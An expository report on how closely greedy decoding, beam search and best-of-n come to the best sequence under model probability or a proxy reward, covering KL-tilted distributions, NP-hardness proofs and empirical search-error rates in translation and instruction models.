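# How close decoding-time search comes to the best sequence under a proxy reward

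## What does it mean for a decoder to fall short of the best sequence?

Given the start of a passage, a large language model outputs only a probability for each possible next piece of text. A separate procedure, the decoder, uses these probabilities to produce a finished response. The same translation model can produce a sensible German sentence with one decoder and an empty string with another.

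Many decoders aim to find the complete response with the highest score. The score may be the model's own probability for the response, or it may come from a second model trained to predict which responses people like. There are far too many possible responses to score them all, so a practical decoder examines a tiny fraction and may miss the highest-scoring one. How far its chosen response scores below the maximum is a separate question from whether the highest-scoring response is any good.

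### Sequences and scores

The pieces of text, called tokens, are usually common words or fragments of rarer ones. Most current models get their tokens from byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives a toy example in which the string abcababc becomes dcddc when d replaces ab, and then ede when e replaces dc. Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens.

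The probability of a whole sequence y, given a prompt x, is the product of its next-token probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability and involves no approximation. Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that next-token probabilities and whole-sequence probabilities determine each other. Each text ends with a special end-of-sequence token, so a single distribution can cover both short and long sequences. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to twenty tokens than atoms in the observable universe.

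A scoring function gives a complete sequence a number, such as its probability or a reward. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) distinguish the proxy reward, a score that a computer can calculate, from the true reward, the quality that people want. In *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) describe a reward function as a stand-in for what the user would accept, and a learned scoring function as a stand-in for that reward. The number a decoder maximises can therefore be two approximations away from what the user wants.

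During search, a decoder can compute the exact probability of an unfinished sequence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens so far, but it usually has no reward to go by, because most reward functions apply only to complete responses.

### The basic decoders

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step and never revises an earlier choice. It takes little compute and is still common, but it can miss a very probable word that follows a less probable one, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Tokens*, their survey of decoding methods.

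Beam search keeps a fixed number k of partial sequences. At each step it extends all of them by every possible token and keeps the k most probable results, so a beam of width one is greedy decoding. Wang and colleagues write that beam search consistently finds more probable sequences than greedy decoding does. They are describing what happens in practice. Beam search can still do worse, because other prefixes can push out the one greedy decoding would have followed and then lead to less probable complete sequences.

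Sampling draws each token at random from the model's next-token probabilities, so each complete sequence appears with the probability the model assigns it. A temperature setting sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities, and sampling becomes greedy decoding as the temperature falls to zero. Sampling is not designed to find the top-scoring sequence, so it makes little sense to count a miss as a failure.

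Best-of-n searches by sampling n complete responses from the reference model (the unmodified language model), scoring each with the proxy reward and returning the one with the highest score. It needs no access to the model's internals, but it can return only responses that the reference model generated.

### A small example

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes decoding as a search tree in which each level adds one token and the number of branches grows exponentially. A two-level tree can show most of what can go wrong. In this example, the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, the second token is equally likely to be any of the ten tokens c1 to c10. After B, it is always c1. Every sequence stops after two tokens, and a proxy reward scores it.

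| Sequence | Probability | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A c1 | 0.06 | 1 |
| A c2 to A c10 | 0.06 each | 0 |
| B c1 | 0.40 | 0.6 |

Greedy decoding picks A because its probability is 0.6 and B's is 0.4. It then has to choose among ten equally likely continuations, each of which gives a sequence of probability 0.06, while the best sequence has probability 0.40. Beam search of width 2 keeps both A and B after the first step, compares the ten sequences at 0.06 with the one at 0.40, and returns B c1, the most probable sequence.

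Greedy decoding can fall arbitrarily far short of the best sequence. If a thousand equally likely tokens followed A, greedy decoding would end with a sequence of probability 0.0006, while the best sequence would still have probability 0.40. The wider beam can also miss the best sequence. It succeeds here because B survives the first cut, but it would have dropped B if two other first tokens had been more probable.

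Neither beam search nor greedy decoding looks for the sequence with the highest reward, A c1. Beam search returns a sequence with reward 0.6, and greedy decoding with random tie-breaking gets an average reward of 0.1, since it produces A c1 one time in ten. Best-of-n does look for A c1, but each draw has only a 6% chance of producing it, so ten draws find it about 46% of the time.

### Search errors and model errors

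Stahlberg and Byrne count a search error whenever the decoder fails to find the sequence with the model's highest score. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) defines a model error as the model giving a higher probability to a worse translation. When the score is a reward, the matching term is reward error, which means that a bad response has the highest reward. In the small tree, greedy decoding makes a search error and beam search does not, but this doesn't show whether B c1 is a good answer.

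*Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment* (Josifoski, Peyrard and colleagues, 2022) uses an invented example to distinguish search errors from model errors. Someone asks for the shortest name of a US president, and the model's training data end before Joe Biden took office. Greedy decoding returns "James" because "Ja" is the most probable opening fragment. Beam search finds "John", the most probable complete answer. The correct answer is "Joe", to which the model gives a very low probability. "James" is a search error because the search missed a more probable answer, while "John" is a model error that even a perfect search would return.

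They call quality on a given task utility, and they give three reasons why it diverges from probability: imperfect training, a difference between training and test data, and a change in what people want from the model after training. They measured this divergence on several tasks, using models that are now old. When a model extracted facts from text much like its training text, most outputs matched the reference answer exactly, and the choice of decoder hardly mattered. In machine translation, probability and quality were negatively correlated across outputs, at −0.56 for beam search and −0.52 for greedy decoding. When the goal changed to avoiding toxic text, which GPT-2 was not trained to do, the correlation was close to zero.

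The translation figure pools outputs for different source sentences, so it does not show that the more probable of two translations of the same sentence tends to be worse. Josifoski and colleagues also compared the five leading beam candidates for each input, and found that probability and quality agreed well wherever the outputs were good. For protein sequences, where the new goal was insolubility, the two disagreed even among these five candidates. A search that found more probable sequences would presumably have made those outputs worse.

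Telling the two kinds of error apart in practice requires a known correct answer. *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (2021) applies the test to symbolic mathematics by comparing the model's probability for the correct solution with its probability for the solution that beam search returned. The error comes from search if the correct solution has the higher probability. In 91.6% of the failures on one validation set, the correct solution had the lower probability, so a better search would not have helped.

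"Model error" is a slightly misleading name, however, because the most probable sequence can be a poor choice even when every probability is right. Welleck and colleagues borrow the example of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The single most probable result of a hundred tosses is a hundred heads, but that is not a typical run. *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) repeats the warning that a high-probability output need not be the best in quality, and lists empty outputs, repetitions and copies of the input among the results of wider beams.

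### Two benchmarks for "best"

The obvious benchmark is the single highest-scoring sequence. For a scoring function s, it is

$$y^{*}=\arg\max_{y}\,s(y)$$

In the small tree, the best sequence y* is B c1 when s is the model's probability and A c1 when s is the proxy reward.

The other benchmark is a distribution over sequences. It suits cases where the reward is only a proxy, and where a response that the reference model would almost never produce deserves some suspicion. The usual measure of how far a method's output distribution π has moved from the reference distribution p is the KL divergence, in units called nats:

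$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)=\sum_{y}\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as π concentrates on sequences that are rare under p. The KL-regularised objective charges for this movement:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$$

Here r is the reward, and β sets how much the reward counts against the charge. Exactly one distribution maximises J, and it has a simple form, the tilted distribution:

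$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{p(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z_\beta},\qquad Z_\beta=\sum_{y}p(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

The proof takes two lines. Taking logarithms in the formula for π_β expresses the reward as (1/β)(log(π_β(y)/p(y)) + log Z_β). Substituting this into J gives the identity that *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) uses, in slightly different notation:

$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z_\beta-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$$

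Only the last term depends on π, and it vanishes when π equals π_β. Any other distribution falls short by exactly 1/β times its KL divergence from π_β. Papers define β differently. This report multiplies the reward by β, so a large value means strong tilting, as in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025). Welleck and colleagues divide the reward by β, so a small value means strong tilting.

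In the small tree the tilt works as follows.

| β | A c1 | B c1 | Other A sequences | Expected reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.79 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.11 | under 0.001 | 0.96 | 2.26 |
| no limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.81 |

At β = 0, the tilted distribution is the reference model. As β grows without limit, it becomes plain reward maximisation over the sequences that the reference model can produce. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that the values in between give the best trade-offs between reward and KL divergence. Aminian and colleagues show that, with a bounded reward, the limiting distribution puts all its probability on the top-reward sequences, so the two benchmarks coincide in this limit.

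They disagree away from that end. At β = 5, a decoder that always returned A c1 would match the best sequence but still fall 0.13 short on J, because returning only one sequence incurs a penalty of 2.81 nats.

Sampling directly from a real model's tilted distribution is infeasible because choosing even one token correctly requires a sum over every possible continuation. Khalaf and colleagues point out that the number of continuations grows exponentially with the remaining length. Practical methods such as best-of-n therefore approximate the distribution. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows at most about as fast as the logarithm of n.

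### Stating the gap

The error rate is the share of prompts on which the decoder misses the top score. Stahlberg and Byrne built a search that always finds the optimum, so they could compute this rate exactly. For English–German translation with a beam of width ten, it was 57.7%. Most researchers have no such search and count only the misses they can prove. *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) counts a search error only when the correct transcript has a higher model probability than the returned one. It reports a search error rate of at most 1%, with far more model errors, but the true search error rate may be higher because a third transcript might outscore both.

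An error rate also counts small and large shortfalls equally, while the difference in score measures their size. Greedy decoding in the small tree loses 0.34 in probability, or 1.90 nats in log-probability. As a ratio, its probability is 0.06/0.40, or 15% of the optimum. When the optimum is unknown, researchers sometimes divide by a baseline instead. *Neural Machine Translation* plots the log-probabilities from wider beams relative to those from greedy decoding, which measures the improvement over greedy decoding but not the remaining distance to the optimum.

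Ratios suit probabilities, which have a natural zero, but rewards often don't have one. In the small tree, B c1 has 60% of the top reward. If every reward rose by 10, that figure would be 96%, even though the responses would be the same. The difference would still be 0.4, and the tilted distribution would also stay the same, because the added constant cancels when dividing by Z_β.

All these measures use the score that the decoder searches on, whereas regret uses the true reward. Aminian and colleagues define regret as the expected true reward of an optimal distribution minus that of the method under study. The optimal distribution may be either the one that always returns a response with the highest true reward or the tilted distribution built on the true reward.

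A decoder can have a smaller search gap than another but a larger regret. Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward for every sequence in the small tree except A c1, which has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.2. B c1 then has the highest true reward, at 0.6. An exhaustive search on the proxy returns A c1, with a search gap of zero and a regret of 0.4. Beam search on probability returns B c1, with a search gap of 0.4 and a regret of zero.

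## Why can no efficient decoder be guaranteed to find the best sequence?

Sampling a sequence from a language model is easy, and so is calculating the probability of a given sequence. Finding the most probable sequence is harder, because it means comparing all the alternatives.

Some simple models allow a shortcut that finds the best sequence without listing every possible sequence. For language models in general, several proofs show that no efficient shortcut exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

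### The shortcut for Markov models

In a first-order Markov model, the next token depends only on the current one. Suppose two prefixes of the same length end in the same token. Any continuation is equally probable after either prefix, so the less probable prefix can never overtake the other and the search can discard it. It needs to keep only the best prefix for each possible last token. If M_t(v) is the probability of the best prefix of length t that ends in v, then

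$$M_t(v)=\max_{u}\,M_{t-1}(u)\,p(v\mid u)$$

This is dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and twenty steps, it takes about 20 billion multiplications, even though there are about 10^90 possible sequences.

With a language model, the search can no longer discard prefixes in this way. "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is" end in the same word, but "Paris" is probable after only one of them. The less probable prefix may have the better continuation, so the search has to keep both. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022) traces the problem to the model's hidden state, which depends on the entire history. In the worst case, the table needs an entry for every prefix and saves nothing. A limited context window doesn't help much. A model that uses only the last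 w tokens is formally a Markov model, but it has one state for each possible window, and the number of windows grows exponentially with w.

### A language model built from a logic puzzle

Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, show that no efficient algorithm can be guaranteed to find the best sequence, on an assumption explained below. They turn a logic puzzle into a language model whose most probable sequence solves the puzzle, so any efficient decoder guaranteed to find that sequence would also solve the puzzle efficiently.

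The puzzle, called satisfiability or SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a logical formula's variables makes the whole formula true. A computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions can be checked this fast. SAT is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm for SAT exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

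For a formula with m variables, Pachet and Roy's model works as follows.

1. In each of the first m steps, the next token is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. The resulting m bits assign true or false to every variable, and each assignment has probability 2^-m.
2. If the assignment makes the formula true, the sequence ends at the next step with certainty.
3. If it makes the formula false, the next token is one of two fillers, b0 or b1, with probability 1/2 each, and then the sequence ends.

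Every next-token probability is quick to compute, since the only substantial step is evaluating the formula on values already chosen. A satisfying assignment gives one complete sequence of probability 2^-m, while a failing assignment splits that probability equally between two, so each has probability 2^-(m+1).

The formula (v1 or v2) and (not v1 or v3) and (not v2 or not v3) is true under two of its eight possible truth assignments.

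| First three bits | Formula | Complete sequences | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 010 and 101 | True | 2 | 1/8 |
| The other six | False | 12 | 1/16 |

A decoder that always returns the most probable sequence must return 010 or 101 here. Any formula has a solution exactly when the first m bits of the decoder's output satisfy it, so checking those bits solves the puzzle. Finding the most probable sequence is therefore NP-hard. The model's probabilities don't guide greedy decoding or beam search, because all choices are equally probable until the last bit is in place.

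Pachet and Roy also consider whether any sequence of a given length reaches a given probability. This yes-or-no question is NP-complete. It is NP-hard, and it is in NP because anyone can check a proposed sequence by multiplying its token probabilities.

The proof needs a model that can evaluate logical formulas, but Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) proved NP-hardness for a much simpler class of models in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. In these models, the score of each possible next token is a weighted sum of products of at most three tokens. They used the max-cut problem, in which the goal is to divide a network's nodes into two groups so that as many linked pairs as possible are separated. The early tokens place each node in a group at random. A later token is more probable when the division separates more linked pairs, so the most probable sequence gives the best division.

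### Close approximations are hard too

In Pachet and Roy's model, a failing sequence is half as probable as a satisfying one. A decoder guaranteed to find a sequence with at least half of the maximum probability could therefore return a failing one. A small change to the model prevents this. The derivation below is based on their construction but is not a theorem in their paper.

After a failing assignment, let the model output k filler tokens instead of one, each b0 or b1 with probability 1/2. Each failing assignment now spreads its probability over 2^k complete sequences, while a satisfying assignment still has only one:

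$$\frac{p(\text{satisfying sequence})}{p(\text{failing sequence})}=\frac{2^{-m}}{2^{-(m+k)}}=2^{k}$$

Suppose a decoder always returns a sequence whose probability is more than 1/2^k of the maximum. If the formula has a solution, the maximum is 2^-m, and every failing sequence has at most 1/2^k of that probability. The decoder must then return a solution, so it solves SAT.

With k = 20, the ratio is about a million, or 13.9 nats in log-probability. The value of k can also grow with the puzzle. If k = m², the sequence length is still polynomial in m, and the next-token probabilities are still quick to compute. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time decoder is guaranteed to come within any constant factor of the best probability for all such models, or even within a factor of 2^m. If the model adds k copies of b0 with certainty after each satisfying assignment, all sequences have the same length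 and the ratio is still 2^k, so the gap doesn't come from the extra length of the failing sequences.

The tilted distribution, the other benchmark for a decoder, runs into similar trouble. Pachet and Roy show that computing the total probability of all sequences of a given length is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of a SAT formula. In their original model, the sequences of length m+1, counting the end-of-sequence token, are exactly the satisfying ones, so their total probability is S/2^m, where S is the number of solutions. Now give these sequences a reward of 1 and all others a reward of 0. The normalising constant of the tilted distribution follows directly:

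$$Z_\beta=1+(e^{\beta}-1)\,\frac{S}{2^{m}}$$

Anyone who could compute Z_β exactly could also calculate the number of solutions. Sampling from the tilted distribution can be easier than computing Z_β, but not when the tilt is strong. If e^β = 2^(m+1) and the formula has at least one solution, more than two-thirds of the tilted probability falls on solutions, so an efficient sampler would find a solution within a few draws.

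### Recurrent networks

In *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) obtained hardness results for deciding whether a single-layer recurrent network gives any string a probability above a given threshold. A recurrent network takes in one token at a time, updates a vector of numbers called the hidden state, and computes the next-token probabilities from it.

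Without further restrictions, this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm, however slow, answers it correctly for every network. The proof builds a network that simulates an arbitrary computer program. Some string has a probability of at least 0.25 if the program halts, and no string has a probability above 0.12 if it never halts. An algorithm that could distinguish these cases would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

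Part of the difficulty is that some of these networks may never finish a string. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an unusual coin. If the first toss is heads, every later toss is heads and the sequence never ends. If it is tails, the sequence has a one-in-two chance of ending at each later step. So only half the total probability goes to finite sequences.

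Chen and colleagues call a network consistent if the probabilities of all finite strings add up to 1. For consistent networks, brute force can decide whether any string has a probability above a threshold c. An algorithm lists the strings one by one and adds up their probabilities. It returns yes if it finds a string above c, and no once the total exceeds 1 − c, because too little probability remains for any other string to exceed c. This can take an extremely long time. Chen and colleagues prove that no computable function of the network's size bounds the length of the most probable string.

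Practical decoders stop at a maximum length, so the result for strings of polynomial length is more relevant to them, and in that case the problem is NP-complete. The proof starts from a puzzle with n yes-or-no variables and k linear inequalities. The network generates n almost fair bits and then ends the string with probability (d+1)/(k+2), where d is the number of inequalities that the bits satisfy. With eight inequalities, the string ends with probability 0.9 after a full solution and 0.8 after an assignment that satisfies seven. Every probability in this network is above zero, as in real models, so the hardness does not depend on the certainties in Pachet and Roy's construction.

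The same proof shows that the problem is APX-hard. Unless P = NP, this means that for some constant factor, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within that factor of the best. A guarantee with a worse constant factor might still be possible. The derivation with k filler tokens rules that out for the broader class of models in Pachet and Roy's paper, but it does not show that single-layer recurrent networks can carry out the construction.

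### When the decoder can only query a reward

In the results so far, the decoder can inspect the full model, and the search is hard because of the amount of computation it requires. A reward can create a different obstacle. Suppose the decoder can submit a complete sequence and receive its score, but has no other information about the reward. Among all sequences of length L over a vocabulary V, one scores 1 and the rest score 0.

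Each query that returns 0 eliminates one sequence and provides no information about the others, so the best strategy is to try sequences in any order without repeats. If the rewarded sequence is equally likely to be anywhere, the expected number of queries is (|V|^L + 1)/2. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018), a survey of such query problems, reports that no randomised strategy has a better worst case. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) infers from this that hill-climbing and evolutionary algorithms also need exponential time. For a response of five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, the expected number of queries is about 1.7 × 10^22, which would take over 500 million years at a million queries per second.

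Settling for an approximation doesn't help, because every other sequence scores 0. After q queries, a decoder may also return one sequence that it hasn't tried, so it succeeds for at most q + 1 of the |V|^L possible positions of the rewarded sequence. For some position, its expected score is therefore at most

$$\frac{q+1}{|V|^{L}}$$

No useful approximation ratio is possible with a feasible number of queries. The expected shortfall is almost 1, and adding a constant to every score would not change it.

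This argument does not depend on P ≠ NP. A problem can require few queries but a very large amount of computation, as the survey illustrates with the problem of finding the largest fully connected group in a network of n nodes. The problem is NP-hard, but about n²/2 queries are enough to learn which nodes are linked, and the rest is computation, which the query count does not include. SAT is a more extreme case because a decoder that can read the formula needs no queries but may still need an exponential amount of computation.

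A similar obstacle can arise when the reward is known but the language model is a black box. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that generates strings of bits. The last bit makes the number of ones odd, except after one secret prefix, where it makes the number even. The task is to produce a string with an even number of ones that the model could generate. Parity is easy to check, but the decoder has to find the secret prefix, and the expected number of queries grows exponentially with the string's length.

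### What worst-case hardness leaves open

An NP-hardness proof covers a family of problems of growing size, so Pachet and Roy treat the model itself as part of the input. They prove that no efficient decoder works for every model in the family, but this does not show that any particular trained model is hard to search.

Trained models may well be much easier to search exactly. Adding tokens to a prefix can only lower its probability, so an exact search can discard any prefix that is less probable than the best complete sequence found so far. In the SAT model, this rule discards no assignment until the search has found a solution, because all assignments are equally probable. A trained model often concentrates its probability on a few continuations, and then the rule can remove most of the search tree. *Exact Decoding on Latent Variable Conditional Models is NP-Hard* (2014) reports that exact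 search was fast for this reason on an NP-hard problem in an older class of models. Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search also worked for translation.

A related problem is finding the most probable way to split a given text into tokens. Dynamic programming solves it for a model in which each token depends only on the previous one, but Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, proved it NP-complete for general language models. Even so, when they searched with Gemma, Llama 2 and Mamba, the standard split was usually the most probable one they found. In one exception, Gemma gave the standard split of "Hypnopaturist" only 0.04% of the word's probability, and another split 99.5%. Their search time grew exponentially with the length of the text, so the evidence comes from short strings.

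Huang and colleagues identify a condition that removes the hardness. Suppose a decoder runs best-of-n with N draws and uses the model's own probability as the score. Let P be the total probability of all sequences that are close enough to the best to count as a success. The decoder then succeeds with probability at least 1 − ρ if

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{P}$$

If the probability P that a single draw succeeds is 1%, 300 draws give a 95% chance of at least one success. In the SAT model with 50 variables and a single solution, P is 2^-50, and the same formula gives about 3 × 10^15 draws. Long responses can also require too many draws, even without a logic puzzle. If the best sequence has 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, its total probability is about 7 × 10^-10. Sampling would then need around four billion draws for the same 95% chance, unless many other sequences come close enough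 to count.

The query argument also weakens when the scores carry partial information. If the reward counts how many bits match a hidden target, a decoder can change one bit at a time, keep the changes that raise the score, and find the target in about as many queries as there are bits. Checking unfinished sequences can help as much. Botta and colleagues consider searching for one particular string of D bits under a uniform model. Sampling complete strings takes 2^D · D calls to the model on average, or about 21 million for twenty bits. A perfect verifier, which reports whether a prefix can still lead to the target, reduces this to 2D calls, or 40.

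However, a perfect verifier may be impossible to compute efficiently. In the SAT model, it would have to determine whether the bits chosen so far extend to a solution. A decoder could use it to solve any formula by fixing one variable at a time, with at most two checks per variable. So unless P = NP, any efficient verifier makes mistakes on some of these models.

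## How far do greedy and beam search miss the model's most probable sequence?

In machine translation, greedy decoding and beam search often miss the model's most probable sequence, and missing it usually improves the output. On one standard test set, the model's most probable translation was empty for about half the sentences. On tasks where each input has a single right answer, both decoders almost always find the most probable sequence.

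Measuring these rates exactly requires a search that always finds the optimum. The NP-hardness results don't rule out such a search for a particular trained model.

### How exact search works

Stahlberg and Byrne combined beam search with depth-first search, which follows one prefix as far as it can before going back to try another.

1. Beam search finds a complete translation. Its log-probability becomes the starting value of a bound, γ.
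2. The exact search begins with an empty prefix and tries every possible next token, starting with the end-of-sequence token.
3. If a prefix's log-probability is below γ, the search drops the prefix and all its continuations.
4. If a complete translation has a log-probability above γ, that value becomes the new γ.
5. When no prefixes remain, the translation that set γ is the most probable one.

Step 3 is safe because adding tokens can only lower a prefix's probability. Suppose the starting bound in the small tree from the first section is 0.06, the probability of greedy decoding's result. The search opens A and finds nothing above 0.06. It then opens B, reaches B c1 and raises the bound to 0.40. With a starting bound of 0.40, it would have dropped all ten continuations of A at once.

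*Best-First Beam Search* (2020) gives a worst-case running time of |V|^n for a vocabulary V and a maximum length n. The actual running time is far lower because the search scores the empty translation at the first step and never follows a less probable prefix. The probabilities of all prefixes of a given length sum to at most 1, so if the empty translation has probability P₀, the search follows at most 1/P₀ prefixes of each length, or 1,000 when P₀ = 1/1000.

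*Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) counted how many prefixes the same algorithm had to evaluate. A thousand were enough for about half of the translation sentences. Some needed around 100,000, but the search always finished within a million.

### Search errors in translation

Stahlberg and Byrne ran exact search on all 2,169 sentences of an English–German news test set, using a standard Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many words and phrases a translation shares with a human reference.

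| Decoder | Search errors | Empty translations | BLEU | Length relative to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0.0% | 29.3 | 1.02 |
| Beam, width 10 | 57.7% | 0.0% | 30.3 | 1.00 |
| Exact | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 | 0.06 |

Beam search with a width of 100 still missed the most probable sequence on 53.6% of sentences, although it took ten times as long as with a width of 10.

Most of these errors occur on sentences whose most probable translation is empty. Neither greedy decoding nor beam search ever returned an empty translation, so both missed the optimum on all of these sentences, which account for 51.8 of beam search's 57.7 percentage points of error. On the other 48.2% of sentences, beam search was fairly good at finding the most probable translation, missing it about 12% of the time, while greedy decoding missed it about 45% of the time.

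Beam search misses the empty translation because it doesn't compare prefixes of different lengths. The empty translation is a single end-of-sequence token, which must rank among the ten most probable first tokens to enter a beam of width 10. Otherwise beam search drops it, even if every longer translation later turns out to be less probable. Stahlberg and Byrne name this failure to compare across lengths as one of the main sources of search errors.

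Other architectures had the same problem. The table gives results for an LSTM (a recurrent network), SliceNet (a convolutional network), and two sizes of Transformer.

| Model | Optimum is empty | Search errors, beam 10 | BLEU, beam 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, big | 25.8% | 32.1% | 31.7 |
| Transformer, base | 51.8% | 57.7% | 30.3 |
| SliceNet | 41.2% | 46.0% | 28.8 |
| LSTM | 47.7% | 58.4% | 28.6 |

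The best translation model had the lowest rates of both problems. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because all the models except the base Transformer came from a heavily optimised competition entry. Sentence length also mattered. For source sentences longer than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was almost always empty.

### Correcting for length

Even with the empty translation banned, many of the model's most probable translations are too short. When Stahlberg and Byrne required each translation to be more than a quarter as long as its source, many of the optima were only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source. Exact search did no visible harm when they fixed the translation to a suitable length. It scored 37.0 BLEU at the length of the beam search result, the same as beam search, and 37.9 at the length of the human reference.

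A common remedy is length normalisation, which divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. It makes exact search harder because a longer translation can now score higher than its own prefix, so the search needs a separate bound for each length. Suppose beam search returns ten tokens with a log-probability of −10, an average of −1 per token. A twenty-token translation matches that average at −20, so the search has to keep any twenty-token candidate above −20. Stahlberg and Byrne gave up on any sentence that took more than a day of computing, and their results cover 48.3% of the test set.

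| Search | BLEU | BLEU, normalised | Relative length | Relative length, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, width 10 | 37.0 | 36.3 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Beam, width 30 | 36.7 | 36.3 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| Exact | 27.2 | 36.4 | 0.74 | 1.03 |

Exact search without normalisation does much better here than on the full test set, presumably because the sentences that finished in time were easier. Normalisation cuts its gap to the best beam result from 9.8 BLEU to 0.6. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that normalisation corrects the length but doesn't fix the underlying modelling problem. The remaining gap is small, though, and on the normalised score exact search does no worse than beam search.

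### Tasks with one right answer

Morphological inflection means producing the right form of a word. Given the German word "Bruder" and the instruction to make it genitive plural, the model should write "Brüder". There is nearly always one correct answer. In *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021) ran exact search on this task in 90 languages. They used two models, a Transformer and a neural version of the hidden Markov model, an older type of sequence model.

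| Model | Search errors, greedy | Search errors, beam 10 | Optimum is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.68% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden Markov model | 6.20% | 2.33% | 2.03% |

For comparison, their German–English translation model had a search error rate of 44.3% even with a beam width of 100. The inflection Transformer's best answer had an average log-probability of −0.617, against −6.56 for the empty string. With a gap that large, a decoder is unlikely to make a search error, and the Transformer's accuracy was 90.37% under both beam search and exact search.

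The hidden Markov model's accuracy fell slightly as the search improved, from 86.03% with greedy decoding to 85.60% with exact search. The cases where its most probable output was the empty string came mostly from languages with little training data. For Zarma, which had 56 training examples, this happened 81.25% of the time.

Inflection differs from translation in several ways, including its short outputs and small alphabet. Stahlberg and colleagues made a closer comparison by training the same Transformer architecture to translate and to correct grammatical errors. A corrected sentence can be as long as a translation, but there are fewer acceptable ways to write it. They measured this variation by collecting several human answers for each input and dividing the average number of edits needed to turn one answer into another by the average answer length.

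In grammar correction, beam search made no search errors at widths above 10, and exact search finished within 1,000 evaluations for nearly all sentences. In translation, a beam of width 500 still missed the most probable sequence for more than 20% of sentences in every language pair. Within each task, more ambiguous sentences produced more greedy search errors than other sentences of similar length, but the relationship was weak, with rank correlations of 0.18 to 0.24. Ambiguity, which is higher in translation, therefore explains the difference between the tasks much better than it predicts which sentences will have search errors.

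In the same experiments, Stahlberg and colleagues compared the total probability of the 100 most probable outputs with that of the 100 outputs beam search returned. Except for Finnish–English translation, the totals differed by less than 0.001. Even with an error rate above 20%, the loss of probability can therefore be tiny, because each missed translation has very little probability.

### Larger language models

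Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, extended exact search to models with 7 billion parameters by storing the search's intermediate results in less memory. They used 1,000 instructions to test LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose model, and Alpaca and Guanaco, two existing versions of it fine-tuned to follow instructions. They also tested a translation model and a version of GPT-2 that completes stories.

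| Model | Task | Optimum is empty |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | Chinese–English translation | 57.7% |
| GPT-2, 345 million parameters | Story completion | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | Instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | Instructions | 16% |
| Guanaco | Instructions | 7.7% |

These figures don't show what greedy decoding or beam search returned for the same prompts, so they are not search error rates. LLaMA was not trained to follow instructions, so an immediate stop is less surprising from it than from a chatbot. Fine-tuning on data that always contained full responses made empty optima much rarer, but other bad optima remained. Alpaca's most probable sequence was the placeholder "nooutput" for 46 of the 1,000 prompts, and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt.

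The ambiguity of the prompt also mattered here. Under LLaMA, the prompts whose most probable sequence was not empty mostly asked for a fact with a single answer. Under Alpaca and Guanaco, the prompts whose most probable sequence was empty tended to be open-ended.

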